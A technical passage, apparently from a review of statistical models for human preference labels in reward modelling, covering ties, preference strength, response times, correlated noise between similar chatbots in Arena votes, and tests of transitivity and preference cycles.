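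Wang and colleagues conclude that the label format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Their comparison of the two training methods is fair, but it is a weaker test of how scores differ from preferences as judgments. Raters saw both answers when they scored them, so the scores were already partly comparisons. The difference between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference.

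Wang and colleagues also argue that choices pick up finer differences, because raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs whose helpfulness scores were equal. This evidence is weak, because raters could not declare a tie and the researchers averaged only the three most similar labels for each pair. If five raters flip coins between "first slightly better" and "second slightly better", at least three always agree, so the procedure records a preference. With three raters, it records one a quarter of the time. Keeping only the most similar labels also helps to explain why agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 in the raw preferences to 0.84.

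Choices can also reflect differences that should not count. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models as raters in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They recorded which answer in each pair each of four models preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its content. The rewriting reversed about 35% of the raters' preferences when they chose between the two answers, and about 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

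In another test, the judges had to assess only whether answers followed the prompt's formatting instructions, and both answers followed all of them. The judges gave equal scores 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, even though they could. The scores were fine enough to show real differences, because when one answer broke an instruction, the judges reliably scored the better answer higher, even after the researchers had made the worse one more assertive. That change made direct choices much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two of the three instructions.

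So scores are most reliable when the rater has a definite criterion to check, such as whether an answer has three paragraphs. The tests used only language models, so the results may not apply to people. But a person asked to choose between two equally good answers would plausibly also look for a difference, and the most noticeable one may be tone.

### Ties

When a developer forces a choice, indifferent raters pick almost at random. Wang and colleagues left out the tie option to stop raters from avoiding a choice, then discarded the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. Meta collected four grades of preference for its Llama 3 models. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta then merged the top two grades and discarded the rest.

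Statisticians have had models for ties since the 1960s. In 1960, Glenn and David added a threshold τ to Thurstone's Case V, so that a person reports a tie whenever the perceived difference is smaller than τ in either direction. With the gap and the threshold both measured in standard deviations of the difference, this gives

P(A over B) = Φ(gap − τ)

P(B over A) = Φ(−gap − τ)

and a tie takes up the remaining probability. In the earlier example, where forced choices split 69 to 31, the gap is 0.50. With a threshold of 0.25, 60% of people would choose A, 23% would choose B and 17% would call it a tie. If the gap were zero, 20% would call it a tie. Rao and Kupper published the logistic version in 1967.

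Under this model, dropping the ties mostly stretches the whole scale by nearly the same factor, so the relative spacing barely changes. Among the people who choose, 72.5% pick A, which a developer would read as a gap of 0.60 instead of 0.50, and a true gap of 1.00 would be read as about 1.18. The main loss is the discarded labels. This holds only if everyone uses the same threshold for every pair.

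Davidson's model of 1970 has no explicit threshold. It extends Bradley-Terry by making the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two items' strengths, where an item's strength is exp(S):

P(tie) = ν√(w₁w₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + ν√(w₁w₂))

Here w₁ and w₂ are the items' strengths, and ν sets how common ties are. As in the threshold models, ties are most common between items of equal strength. If ties are dropped, the odds between the two items under Davidson's model are the same as in the Bradley-Terry model.

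Liu, Pan and colleagues consider such models unnecessary for reward modelling, because a reward model has to score answers, not predict ties. They keep the usual loss and count a tie as half a win for each answer. If the model currently scores one answer 1.6 higher than the other, a tie produces a gradient of 0.33 towards a smaller gap. A forced coin flip produces the same gradient on average but adds noise, because each label gives either 0.83 towards a smaller gap or 0.17 towards a larger one. "Slightly better" can count as, say, three quarters of a win. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling raters that this label means 75% of people would prefer the answer.

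They tested finer labels on two small models, using a larger reward model instead of people to generate the labels. The table gives the accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels, including ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

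The differences were much smaller on held-out pairs from the training data, under one percentage point. The simulation also assumes that the labels average out to the true share of people who prefer each answer. Real raters who tick "slightly better" may not mean anything that exact.

A second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties raised the Gemma model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% and left the Llama model at about 77%. Both models did slightly worse with half the pairs tied than with no ties. Training on ties alone failed because a model that gives every answer the same score fits such data perfectly. Ties seem worth keeping when raters report them, but there is little evidence that they are more useful than ordinary labels.

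### "Much better" and "slightly better"

If strength labels are informative, people should stand by a strong preference more often than a weak one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reported a small test of this, in which 87 people judged pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Raters could call either answer much better or slightly better, or say the two were about the same. They chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments.

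Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier replies. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). They did so for 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had first called one answer "much better", and for 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only about 1.4 standard errors and comes from only ten people. The 59% is also a little further above chance than it looks, because a rater who switched to "about the same" would not count as agreeing.

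These figures measure the variation in one person's judgments of the same pair, which was the original subject of Thurstone's law. If we ignore ties and assume that all pairs with the same label have the same probability p that the person prefers a given answer, two independent judgments agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 74% agreement for "much better" implies a p of about 85%, and the 59% for "slightly better" implies about 71%. On the Case V scale, the gap for "much better" is a little under twice the gap for "slightly better". With so few pairs, this is only a rough guide to how much weight each label deserves.

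The researchers responded by keeping only the 291 "much better" pairs for their reward model. This discarded useful data, because a weak preference that people repeat 59% of the time still contains some information. The weighted loss in HelpSteer2-Preference would have let them use the weak preferences too.

### Decision time

Response time also gives some information about the strength of a preference, without an extra question, because people usually decide faster when the difference is large. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) measured this effect in an existing dataset of 31,854 choices by 25 people. In each trial, a person chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known, as it was for Weber's weights. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target, and 1.4 seconds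 when the gap was largest.

Xing expressed the results in bits, where one bit is the most that a choice between two options can convey. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The second figure is so low because each bar was the closer one equally often at every size of gap, so which bar a person picked reveals nothing about the size. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is small but far more than the choice did. Extra information like this would be most useful in preference datasets with only one label per pair.

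The time and the choice both depend on the person as well as the pair. How steeply choices responded to the gap varied sixfold between participants, which Xing attributes to differences in attention, effort or eyesight. Each extra second spent looking at one bar went with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about the same rise as for one more step in the true gap, although people may also look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it. Judging tilted bars is also much simpler than judging chatbot answers, where a rater may take longer only because the answers are long.

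*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that compares response times only within a group, such as the pairs judged by one rater, so a slow rater does not make every preference look weak. The method uses only the order of the times. If a rater decided one pair faster than another, training pushes the score gap between the two answers in the first pair above the gap in the second, and also raises the scores of both preferred answers. With simulated choices and response times, the method matched the accuracy of a Bradley-Terry model using 61% to 83% of the data.

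When Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on real labels from MultiPref, grouping pairs by rater and text length, the version that used response times did poorly. They suggest that the recorded times were misleading because the raters also had to state the strength of each preference, judge several qualities and write justifications. When the method instead used the raters' own labels of preference strength, "slight" or "clear", it scored 0.6 percentage points higher than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2, but the difference was not statistically significant over 30 training runs.

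Agreement between raters was the signal that did work. Ranking pairs by how many of their four raters agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points, and the method then matched Bradley-Terry with about 30% fewer pairs. But a developer has to pay for four labels on every pair to measure that agreement, whereas a response time costs almost nothing to record.

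## When some pairs are noisier than others

Case V and the Bradley-Terry model treat every comparison as equally noisy. Reward models that give each answer its own spread relax this assumption, but they still leave out ρ, the correlation between the impressions of two answers, which is a property of the pair rather than of either one.

Mosteller showed in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1951) that a correlation shared by every pair does no harm. Problems arise when some pairs are more correlated than others, as is most likely with items that closely resemble each other.

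### Two recordings of one symphony

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu used a choice between a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony to criticise the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Under that axiom, the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Later authors replaced the music with buses. Suppose half of all passengers prefer the red bus to the blue one, and a second company then starts running red buses that are just as good. The people who preferred blue have no reason to change, so the red buses should split the other half. Under the axiom, however, each of the three buses would get a third of the passengers, so two thirds would travel on red.

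Resemblance also matters when there are only two options, as in most preference data. Suppose one of the Beethoven recordings sounds slightly cleaner. Whether a listener prefers Beethoven or Debussy varies with mood, but a mood for Beethoven increases the appeal of both recordings equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The listener compares them on sound alone and will choose the cleaner one almost every time.

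This follows from Thurstone's equation. If all items have dispersion σ, the standard deviation of the difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)), which shrinks towards zero as ρ approaches 1. Compared with ordinary pairs, whose correlation is ρ₀, the same gap between positions counts for k times as much, where

k = √( (1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ) )

The multiplier k is the pair's decisiveness. Suppose ordinary pairs are uncorrelated, and people would choose A over B 60% of the time if the two were uncorrelated. If A and B instead have a correlation of 0.75, k is 2 and people choose A 69% of the time. At a correlation of 0.99, k is 10 and they choose A 99% of the time.

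A third item, C, is as good as B on average and unrelated to both A and B. People choose B over C 50% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. On a single scale, this implies that they choose A over B 60% of the time. If A and B are near-copies and people actually choose A over B 69% of the time, no three positions on that scale reproduce all three percentages.

Economists use a more general version of this idea, described in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), in which the probability of a choice depends on the gap in value between the options divided by a distance between them. Thurstone's model with correlations is a special case. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, define the distance by how much a person must trade one feature against another to choose between the options. A phone plan at $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with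 one at $10.95 plus $4.45, because the first is cheaper for anyone who uses more than 0.05 gigabytes a month. A plan at $32 plus $1.60 is harder to compare with the $10.95 plan, because it is cheaper only above about 7.4 gigabytes. In experiments with goods, lotteries and delayed payments, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict their own earlier choice on problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest.

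### What choices between two items cannot reveal

The percentage of labels favouring one item over another determines only the ratio of the gap between their positions to the noise in that comparison. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that even the percentages for all pairs together don't resolve this ambiguity. For any three or more items, infinitely many combinations of positions and correlations produce exactly the same percentages. In the simplest case, all items have the same position and every pair splits 50 to 50 whatever the correlations, so even unlimited pairwise labels can't reveal them.

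Choices among three items do contain information about correlation. If three items have equal positions and no correlation, people choose each a third of the time. If two of them have a correlation of 0.75, those two split much of their support, and people choose the third 42% of the time. That share approaches 50%, as in the blue bus example, as the correlation approaches 1. Choices between any two of the items remain evenly split at every correlation. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine all the positions and correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero, an arbitrary unit and any noise that all items share.

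The number of three-way judgments needed grows at least with the square of the number of items. HH-RLHF has 320,000 answers, and the square of that is about 100 billion. Developers therefore could not estimate a correlation for each pair of answers separately. They would have to predict it from features of the text, as they already do with the score.

The benefit was also small on real data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave each model a person's ranking of four items and had it predict that person's choice between two others. On artificial data with equal average positions and random correlations, a model trained on three-way choices was right 67% of the time, compared with 51% for one trained on pairs. On one set of sushi preferences, the three-way model scored 68% and a plain logistic model 66%. On films and jokes, it did no better than the plain model. Some films and dishes are more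 popular than others, and a single score per item captures that.

Correlation mattered more when the researchers used the models to choose two kinds of sushi for a restaurant to serve. The plain model selected fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which had the highest scores. The three-way model replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion and tends to please people who care less for tuna.

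### Relatives in Chatbot Arena

A test on pairwise votes therefore needs information from outside the votes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used the fact that language models come in families. They labelled each pair of models in Arena as two versions of one model (such as GPT-4 from March and from June 2023), two sizes of one generation, two other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then fitted one score per model, and one decisiveness for each kind of pair:

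log-odds = k × (difference in scores)

Unrelated pairs have k = 1 by definition, so the test adds only three unknowns to the Bradley-Terry model. The main data were 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. About 1.14 million remained after the researchers dropped ties and pairs that were rarely compared. A replication in 2025 used a smaller release of about 136,000 votes on 53 newer models.

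| Kind of pair | Decisiveness, 2024 | 95% interval | 2024, ties as half wins | Decisiveness, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

A decisiveness of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while the two models' results against the same opponents imply 60.3%. If unrelated models have uncorrelated noise, the 2024 figures correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. The true correlations are probably higher, because unrelated models also share training data and methods.

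The 2025 figures are in the same direction, and together they differ from the Bradley-Terry predictions (p = 0.004). But with so few votes, the interval for each kind of pair reaches or nearly reaches 1.

Arena doesn't pair its models at random. It shows a new model often after launch, frequently against its predecessor, so voters might have compared a model with its siblings in a different period from its other opponents. Bakshi and colleagues checked this by fitting separate scores for every week, which left the figure for versions at 1.36. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a decisiveness of 0.99. MultiPref, which pairs its six models by design, gave 1.47 for sizes, but with an interval from 0.83 to 2.37.

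How ties are counted matters more. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated models. Counting each tie as half a win for both models roughly halves the excess over 1, as the table shows. People seem either to see no difference between near-copies or to agree fairly well on which is better.

The researchers also measured how alike the answers were. In the 2025 release, each standard deviation of extra similarity in wording raised decisiveness by 12%, and the family labels then added almost nothing to the prediction. Pairs of versions of one model were 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations more similar in wording than the average pair. In a 2024 release that includes the answers, similarity of formatting was the best predictor, and the family labels still added information. In both releases, similarity of wording or format predicted decisiveness better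 than similarity of meaning.

The measurements do not establish that voters find two answers easier to compare when both are bulleted lists in the same style, although this is plausible. Sibling models write alike because they share training, and two models that receive many requests for code will also produce similar-looking answers.

### Better odds, same leaderboard

Correcting for model family barely changed the 2024 leaderboard. The largest change in a model's score was 8 points on Arena's chess-style rating scale, and no two models from the same family swapped places. About 89% of the votes compare models from different families, and those votes mostly determine the scores.

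The odds between related models are less reliable. On votes held out from training, Bakshi and colleagues found that plain scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even. A lab needs these odds to tell whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 decisive votes between the two versions estimated the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left the estimate about 2.5 points off, however many there were.

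More flexible models could in principle discover the unusual pairs from the votes alone. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had already fitted correlated noise to Arena votes, using correlations built from a few shared factors. Bakshi and colleagues compared their own correction with this model and two others. One was a "general preference" model, which gives each chatbot several coordinates and can represent cycles, and the other had a separate decisiveness for every pair. Their correction had six extra parameters, a decisiveness and a tie rate for each of the three relations.

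The six-parameter correction, which uses outside knowledge about which pairs are special, predicted better than every rival on random votes, on pairs of models absent from the training data, and on later votes. The flexible models have hundreds of free parameters, but they barely improved on Bradley-Terry for votes in general and did worse than it on new pairs. When the researchers added the six family parameters to Ameli's model, it did about as well as the correction on random votes from the 2024 log.

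The improvement was still only about 0.1% of the prediction error. On random votes, the tie rates alone accounted for 95% of the improvement. The decisiveness multipliers alone reduced the bias in the odds between relatives from 9% to 4%.

A harder test was inconclusive. The researchers took the multipliers from the 2024 votes, estimated the 2025 models' scores only from votes between unrelated models, and then predicted the votes between relatives. The multipliers reduced prediction error by 0.14 thousandths of a nat per vote, with an interval from −2.92 to 1.68 thousandths. The 2024 multipliers also overcorrected. The best single multiplier for relatives in 2025 was about 1.11, and its interval included 1.

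This test had little chance of succeeding because siblings are typically about half a unit apart in log-odds, and at that distance a 10% error in decisiveness changes the win rate by only one percentage point. The transfer test does not show whether a developer could reuse last year's multipliers.

### Close, or hard to see

Xing also starts from the idea that decisiveness varies between pairs, but explains it by attention. In that model,

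log-odds = η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in quality that a rater would find after careful study, β is how much of that difference gets through to the judgment, and η is a pull towards one answer from its position, format or familiarity. An even split can mean that Δ is small, which Xing calls "hard because close". It can also mean that β is small, or "hard because hidden". Suppose two answers about a medicine are identical except that one gives ten times the correct dose. The difference in quality is enormous, but a rater who skims both will choose almost at random.

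Only the sum η + βΔ can be estimated from the labels, so its two terms cannot be separated, just as the gap cannot be separated from the noise. More labels from equally hurried raters do not help. Even if β is known, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows as 1/(βΔ)², so halving attention, β, quadruples that number. An evenly split pair is therefore not necessarily informative to label.

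If β varies enough between pairs, a reward model can learn the wrong order even when most raters prefer the better item in every pair. In Xing's example, items A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%, because C's flaw is obvious beside B. If each pair appears equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks items by their overall share of wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, so the model ranks B above A.

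This effect could occur whenever comparisons are more decisive for some pairs than for others, for example because B and C are near-copies. But β varies tenfold between pairs in the example, while the largest multiplier in Arena was 1.37.

Bakshi and colleagues argue that the two accounts make opposite predictions about similar items. If noise is correlated, near-copies are easier to tell apart, so votes between them should be more decisive than their scores imply. If attention is the limit, near-copies are harder to tell apart and the votes should be less decisive. The Arena votes were more decisive than the scores implied. The extra ties fit the attention account better, since a voter who misses a small difference may well call a tie. But decisiveness stayed above 1 when those ties counted as half wins, so on balance the data fit correlated noise better.

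The Arena result counts only against the view that similarity usually hides differences, not against attention in general. Xing makes no prediction about near-copies, and β has the same place in the formula as k. Similarity could just as well raise β, because a rater can skip what two answers have in common and spend the time on what differs. Shubatt and Yang give this as one reason why similar options are easier to compare. The Arena result is also an average over thousands of votes, which could easily include a few pairs where nobody noticed a wrong dose.

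### Correlation across people and across prompts

Arena votes, like Thurstone's surveys, mix the judgments of many people, and they also come from many prompts. Two models' noise may therefore be correlated because of voters' tastes, or because both models do well on the same kinds of prompt, even if similarity doesn't make any individual judgment easier.

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows how tastes alone can do this. In an experiment on snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. On one scale, KitKat should then beat Fruit Snacks by more than 84%, but the figure was only 61%. It looks as if the two chocolates were easier to compare. But the same percentages arise if everyone has a fixed ranking and the population divides as follows:

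| Ranking, best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Nobody in this population finds any comparison difficult. In the snack data and in an experiment on image similarity, Si found that differences between people explained the choices better than differences in difficulty did. But differences between people cannot explain every pattern of choices. If 90% choose A over B and 90% choose B over C, at least 80% of people with fixed rankings must place A above C, so fixed rankings could not produce a figure of 60% for A over C. Si shows that adding random error to each person's choices could not produce it either, provided each person has a single scale.

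Arena votes can't separate these sources, because each prompt usually gets one vote from one person. Bakshi and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 200 fixed prompts. Eight chatbots answered the prompts, and four language models chose the best of two or three answers. In sets of three, the researchers replaced an unrelated answer with a near-copy of one of the other two. If the near-copy takes votes mainly from the original, the odds of the remaining answer being chosen over the original should rise, as with the blue bus. The log-odds rose by 0.10 (interval 0.05 to 0.16).

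When the researchers made the comparison separately for each prompt, the rise shrank to 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09), and only two of the four judges showed a clear effect. Siblings tended to do well on the same prompts, which probably explains part of the larger figure.

Human ratings in PRISM, where 1,396 people rated up to four answers on one screen, show a similar pattern. After allowing for each model's average, ratings correlated at 0.50 for two versions of the same model and 0.14 for unrelated models. By Thurstone's formula, that would make pairs of versions 1.31 times as decisive as unrelated pairs. But only two pairs of versions were available, and only Claude 2.0 and 2.1 clearly took votes from each other.

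### Two answers from the same model

Arena's scores average over prompts, whereas a reward model scores an answer to a given prompt. The multipliers from Arena may therefore be too large for reward modelling, and the weak effect within prompts suggests that they are. But preference datasets often pair two answers that one chatbot gave to the same prompt, and these are more closely related than the answers of any two chatbots on the leaderboard.

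Unequal decisiveness would matter mainly in datasets that mix same-model pairs with pairs whose responses come from different chatbots. If all pairs had a decisiveness of 1.2, every learned score gap would be 20% wider, and the developer could compensate by changing the penalty on drifting. If only same-model pairs had that decisiveness, their labels would tend to produce wider gaps than the labels on other pairs, and no single penalty setting would correct both. Direct preference optimization would have the same problem, because it uses one constant to convert all preferences into reward gaps.

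Bakshi and colleagues looked for this effect in 177,467 human choices between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. They gave each summary its own latent quality so that a model would not appear more decisive just because its output was unusually varied. Relative to pairs of one human and one model summary, pairs from a single model had a decisiveness of 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24). The figure was 1.05 for pairs from two versions of one model. For pairs from two model sizes it was 0.89, which is in the opposite direction to the effect.

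Further checks did not support the 1.17 estimate. It was 1.02 (0.94 to 1.08) in the training data alone and 1.08 (0.93 to 1.18) in the validation data, so the combined figure is oddly higher than both. Decisiveness fell as the two summaries became more similar in meaning, whereas in Arena it rose with similarity. The method was also imprecise. When the researchers simulated data with a known decisiveness, their estimates were off by up to half the size of the effect they were looking for. A more thorough calculation barely changed the 1.17 but raised the figure for pairs from two different model families from 1.04 to 1.15, leaving almost no difference between closely related and unrelated models. Bakshi and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

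## Cycles, and whether one scale can hold them

Unequal decisiveness widens some gaps on a scale and narrows others, but the higher-placed item still wins the majority in every pair. A cycle, in which most raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, is a more serious failure because no placement of the three items on a line can match all three majorities.

### Weak, strong and linear transitivity

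Stochastic transitivity is a family of conditions on how the choice probabilities for different pairs relate. When most people choose A over B and most choose B over C, each condition in the table limits how often people can choose A over C. The percentages beside each condition are an example that fails it.

| Condition | Requirement | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Most people choose A over C | 60% | 60% | 45% |
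| Strong | A over C is at least as high as the higher of the other two | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Linear, with a logistic curve | The log-odds of A over C equal the sum of the other two | 69% | 69% | 90% |

Each example meets the conditions in all the rows above it. In the last row, A would have to be preferred to C 83% of the time to fit a Bradley-Terry scale, so 90% is too high.

Only the example for the weak condition is a cycle, because 55% of people choose C over A. Thurstone's law cannot produce a cycle in any of its five cases. Most people choose the item with the higher position, whatever the dispersions and correlations, and positions on a line have an order. A cycle of true majorities would rule out the whole law, including the versions with extra parameters for noise.

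The strong condition is easier to break. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that it holds whenever people compare fixed scores plus independent noise of the same kind. Case V and the Bradley-Terry model both meet it, but unequal dispersions or correlations can break it. In Si's snack experiment, the three figures were 84%, 58% and 61%, which satisfy the weak condition but fail the strong one.

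Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, define the linear condition for comparisons that produce a number, such as the margin in a match. The expected margin between two teams must equal the difference between their scores. When people only choose, the Bradley-Terry model uses the log-odds of the choice in place of the margin.

### Adding up the log-odds around a loop

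A loop is a route through compared pairs that returns to its starting item. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over B are S_A − S_B. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A therefore sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

Xing proves that the reverse also holds. If the log-odds add up to zero around every loop, some set of scores reproduces all of them exactly, and only the zero point is arbitrary. We can find the scores by giving one item a score of 0 and working outwards, adjusting by the log-odds at each step. Two routes to the same item can give different scores only if the log-odds around some loop don't add up to zero.

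The total is 0.80 + 0.80 − 2.20 = −0.60 for the 69–69–90 example, 0.63 for the 70–60–65 example and 1.01 for the 60–60–45 example. A non-zero total rules out a Bradley-Terry scale but does not imply a cycle.

When no scale fits exactly, the log-odds split into a part that some set of scores can produce and a leftover part that runs round the loops. With three equally common pairs, the leftover on each pair is a third of the loop total. The cyclic share, which is the leftover part's share of the squared log-odds, is 92% for the 60–60–45 example, 11% for 70–60–65 and 2% for 69–69–90. Singh and Davidov point out that preferences become intransitive only when the leftover part is larger than the part that scores can produce.

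### Do individuals have cyclic preferences?

Psychologists and economists have argued about this since 1969, when Amos Tversky published an experiment with five gambles. Each participant saw all ten pairs 20 times, mixed with other choices, and had to choose one gamble each time. Tversky counted a participant as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. Some participants' majority preferences formed cycles, and Tversky concluded that individuals can have intransitive preferences.

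In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data with the correct statistical distribution and found that only one of the violations of transitivity was significant. Few researchers noticed their reanalysis. In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over the previous 20 years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. A Bayesian study had meanwhile favoured Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues objected that it left out the most natural rival explanation.

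A cycle can arise because a person's ranking changes from one occasion to the next. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a professor who meets a student three times a week. Each time, the student offers two of three possible meeting places, and the professor picks the one closer to that day's classroom. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Over the term, the professor chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. The majorities form a cycle even though every choice follows a consistent ranking.

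Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different condition, the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Any mixture of consistent rankings satisfies this inequality. The professor's choices only just satisfy it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is 1. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time would violate it, even though those majorities contain no cycle.

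Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 datasets that pooled choices from many people. The percentages fell outside the permitted range in 12 datasets, and the violation was statistically significant in four, when chance alone would produce about five. These datasets can only show whether a population of consistent people could have made the choices. But Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed studies of individuals who chose repeatedly, including Tversky's, and concluded that preferences appear to be generally transitive.

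The triangle inequality also has a weakness, because a person with consistent preferences can violate it by making mistakes. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) give the example of someone who always ranks x above y above z, but errs 5% of the time between neighbours and 25% of the time between x and z. The sum is then 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 1.

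Their own method uses decision times. They assume that the strength of a preference varies around an average from one trial to the next, and that people decide faster when the preference is stronger. Someone who picks x in 12 of 20 trials might still prefer y on average, if the 12 preferences for x were weak and the eight for y were strong. Decision times can rule this out. If choices of x outnumber choices of y among the decisions made within every time limit, such as one second or two, the average must favour x, however the noise is distributed.

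Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing datasets of repeated choices between lotteries. Of the cycles for which the method could establish the preferences, they attributed 19% in one dataset and 14% in the other to genuinely intransitive preferences. These percentages are not the shares of people or choices that are intransitive, because the method cannot establish the preference for many pairs. The percentages also depend on the assumed link between strength of preference and speed of choice.

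In the most frequent intransitive patterns, people repeatedly accepted slightly less money for a slightly better chance of winning, then chose the first lottery, with its much larger prize and much worse chance, over the last. A rater could likewise accept a little less accuracy for a friendlier tone at each step in a series of answers, then prefer the first answer to the last, though choices between lotteries are not evidence that raters do this.

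For a reward model, it makes no difference whether a cycle comes from intransitive preferences or from a changing ranking. The professor's choices are consistent on any given day, but their log-odds add up to 2.08 around the loop, so a model with one score per meeting place cannot reproduce them. A model that also took the day as an input could reproduce them. Pooling raters who each have a consistent but different ranking can also produce a cycle.

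### Votes between chatbots

Xing checked the loop condition on a release of 57,477 Arena votes between 64 chatbots. After dropping ties, Xing kept pairs with at least 100 votes, then kept the largest group of chatbots that these pairs connect. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots. One chatbot's score is fixed at zero, so the fit has 31 free scores for 74 observed log-odds, which leaves 43 independent loops to test.

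Sampling noise gives loops non-zero totals even when a scale is correct. To allow for this, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model, used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times, and calculated the cyclic share each time. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one run in 20. The real votes had a cyclic share of 4.2% (p = 0.008), so Xing rejects the hypothesis that a single set of scores produced them.

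The misfit is very small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. Xing shows that this loss, measured in nats, is about one eighth of the average squared error in log-odds. By that rule, 0.0013 bits corresponds to a typical error of 0.085 in log-odds, or about two percentage points in the win rate of an evenly matched pair. With around 200 votes per pair, chance alone moves an observed win rate by about 3.5 points, so it is unsurprising that no single triangle of chatbots stood out and that the evidence lies in the total over all loops.

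The result also depends on how Xing treated the votes. It held when Xing lowered the minimum to 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or raised it to 200 (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half wins weakened it to p = 0.06, and also including sparsely compared pairs made it insignificant.

None of this establishes that voters' preferences are cyclic. The votes pool many prompts and people, and loop totals also differ from zero when some pairs are more decisive than others. Bakshi and colleagues found such differences for related chatbots, and the triangles with the largest totals in Xing's analysis include closely related versions, though Xing attaches no significance to this. In Bakshi and colleagues' comparison, a model that can represent cycles barely improved predictions of held-out Arena votes.

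Results from professional basketball suggest that flexible models might gain so little partly because a statistically real departure from a single scale can still be of little use for prediction. Singh and Davidov tested nine NBA seasons and rejected a single scale in every one, but the teams involved in cycles changed a good deal from year to year. A team in a cycle one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next, compared with 39% for other teams.

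### When every majority is right and the order is wrong

A small loop total can do more harm in some places than in others. In Xing's example of limited attention, the true order is A, B, C and every majority agrees with it, but the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. The majorities are 60% for A over B, 60% for A over C and 88% for B over C, which give log-odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0. The total around the loop from A to B to C and back to A is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0.

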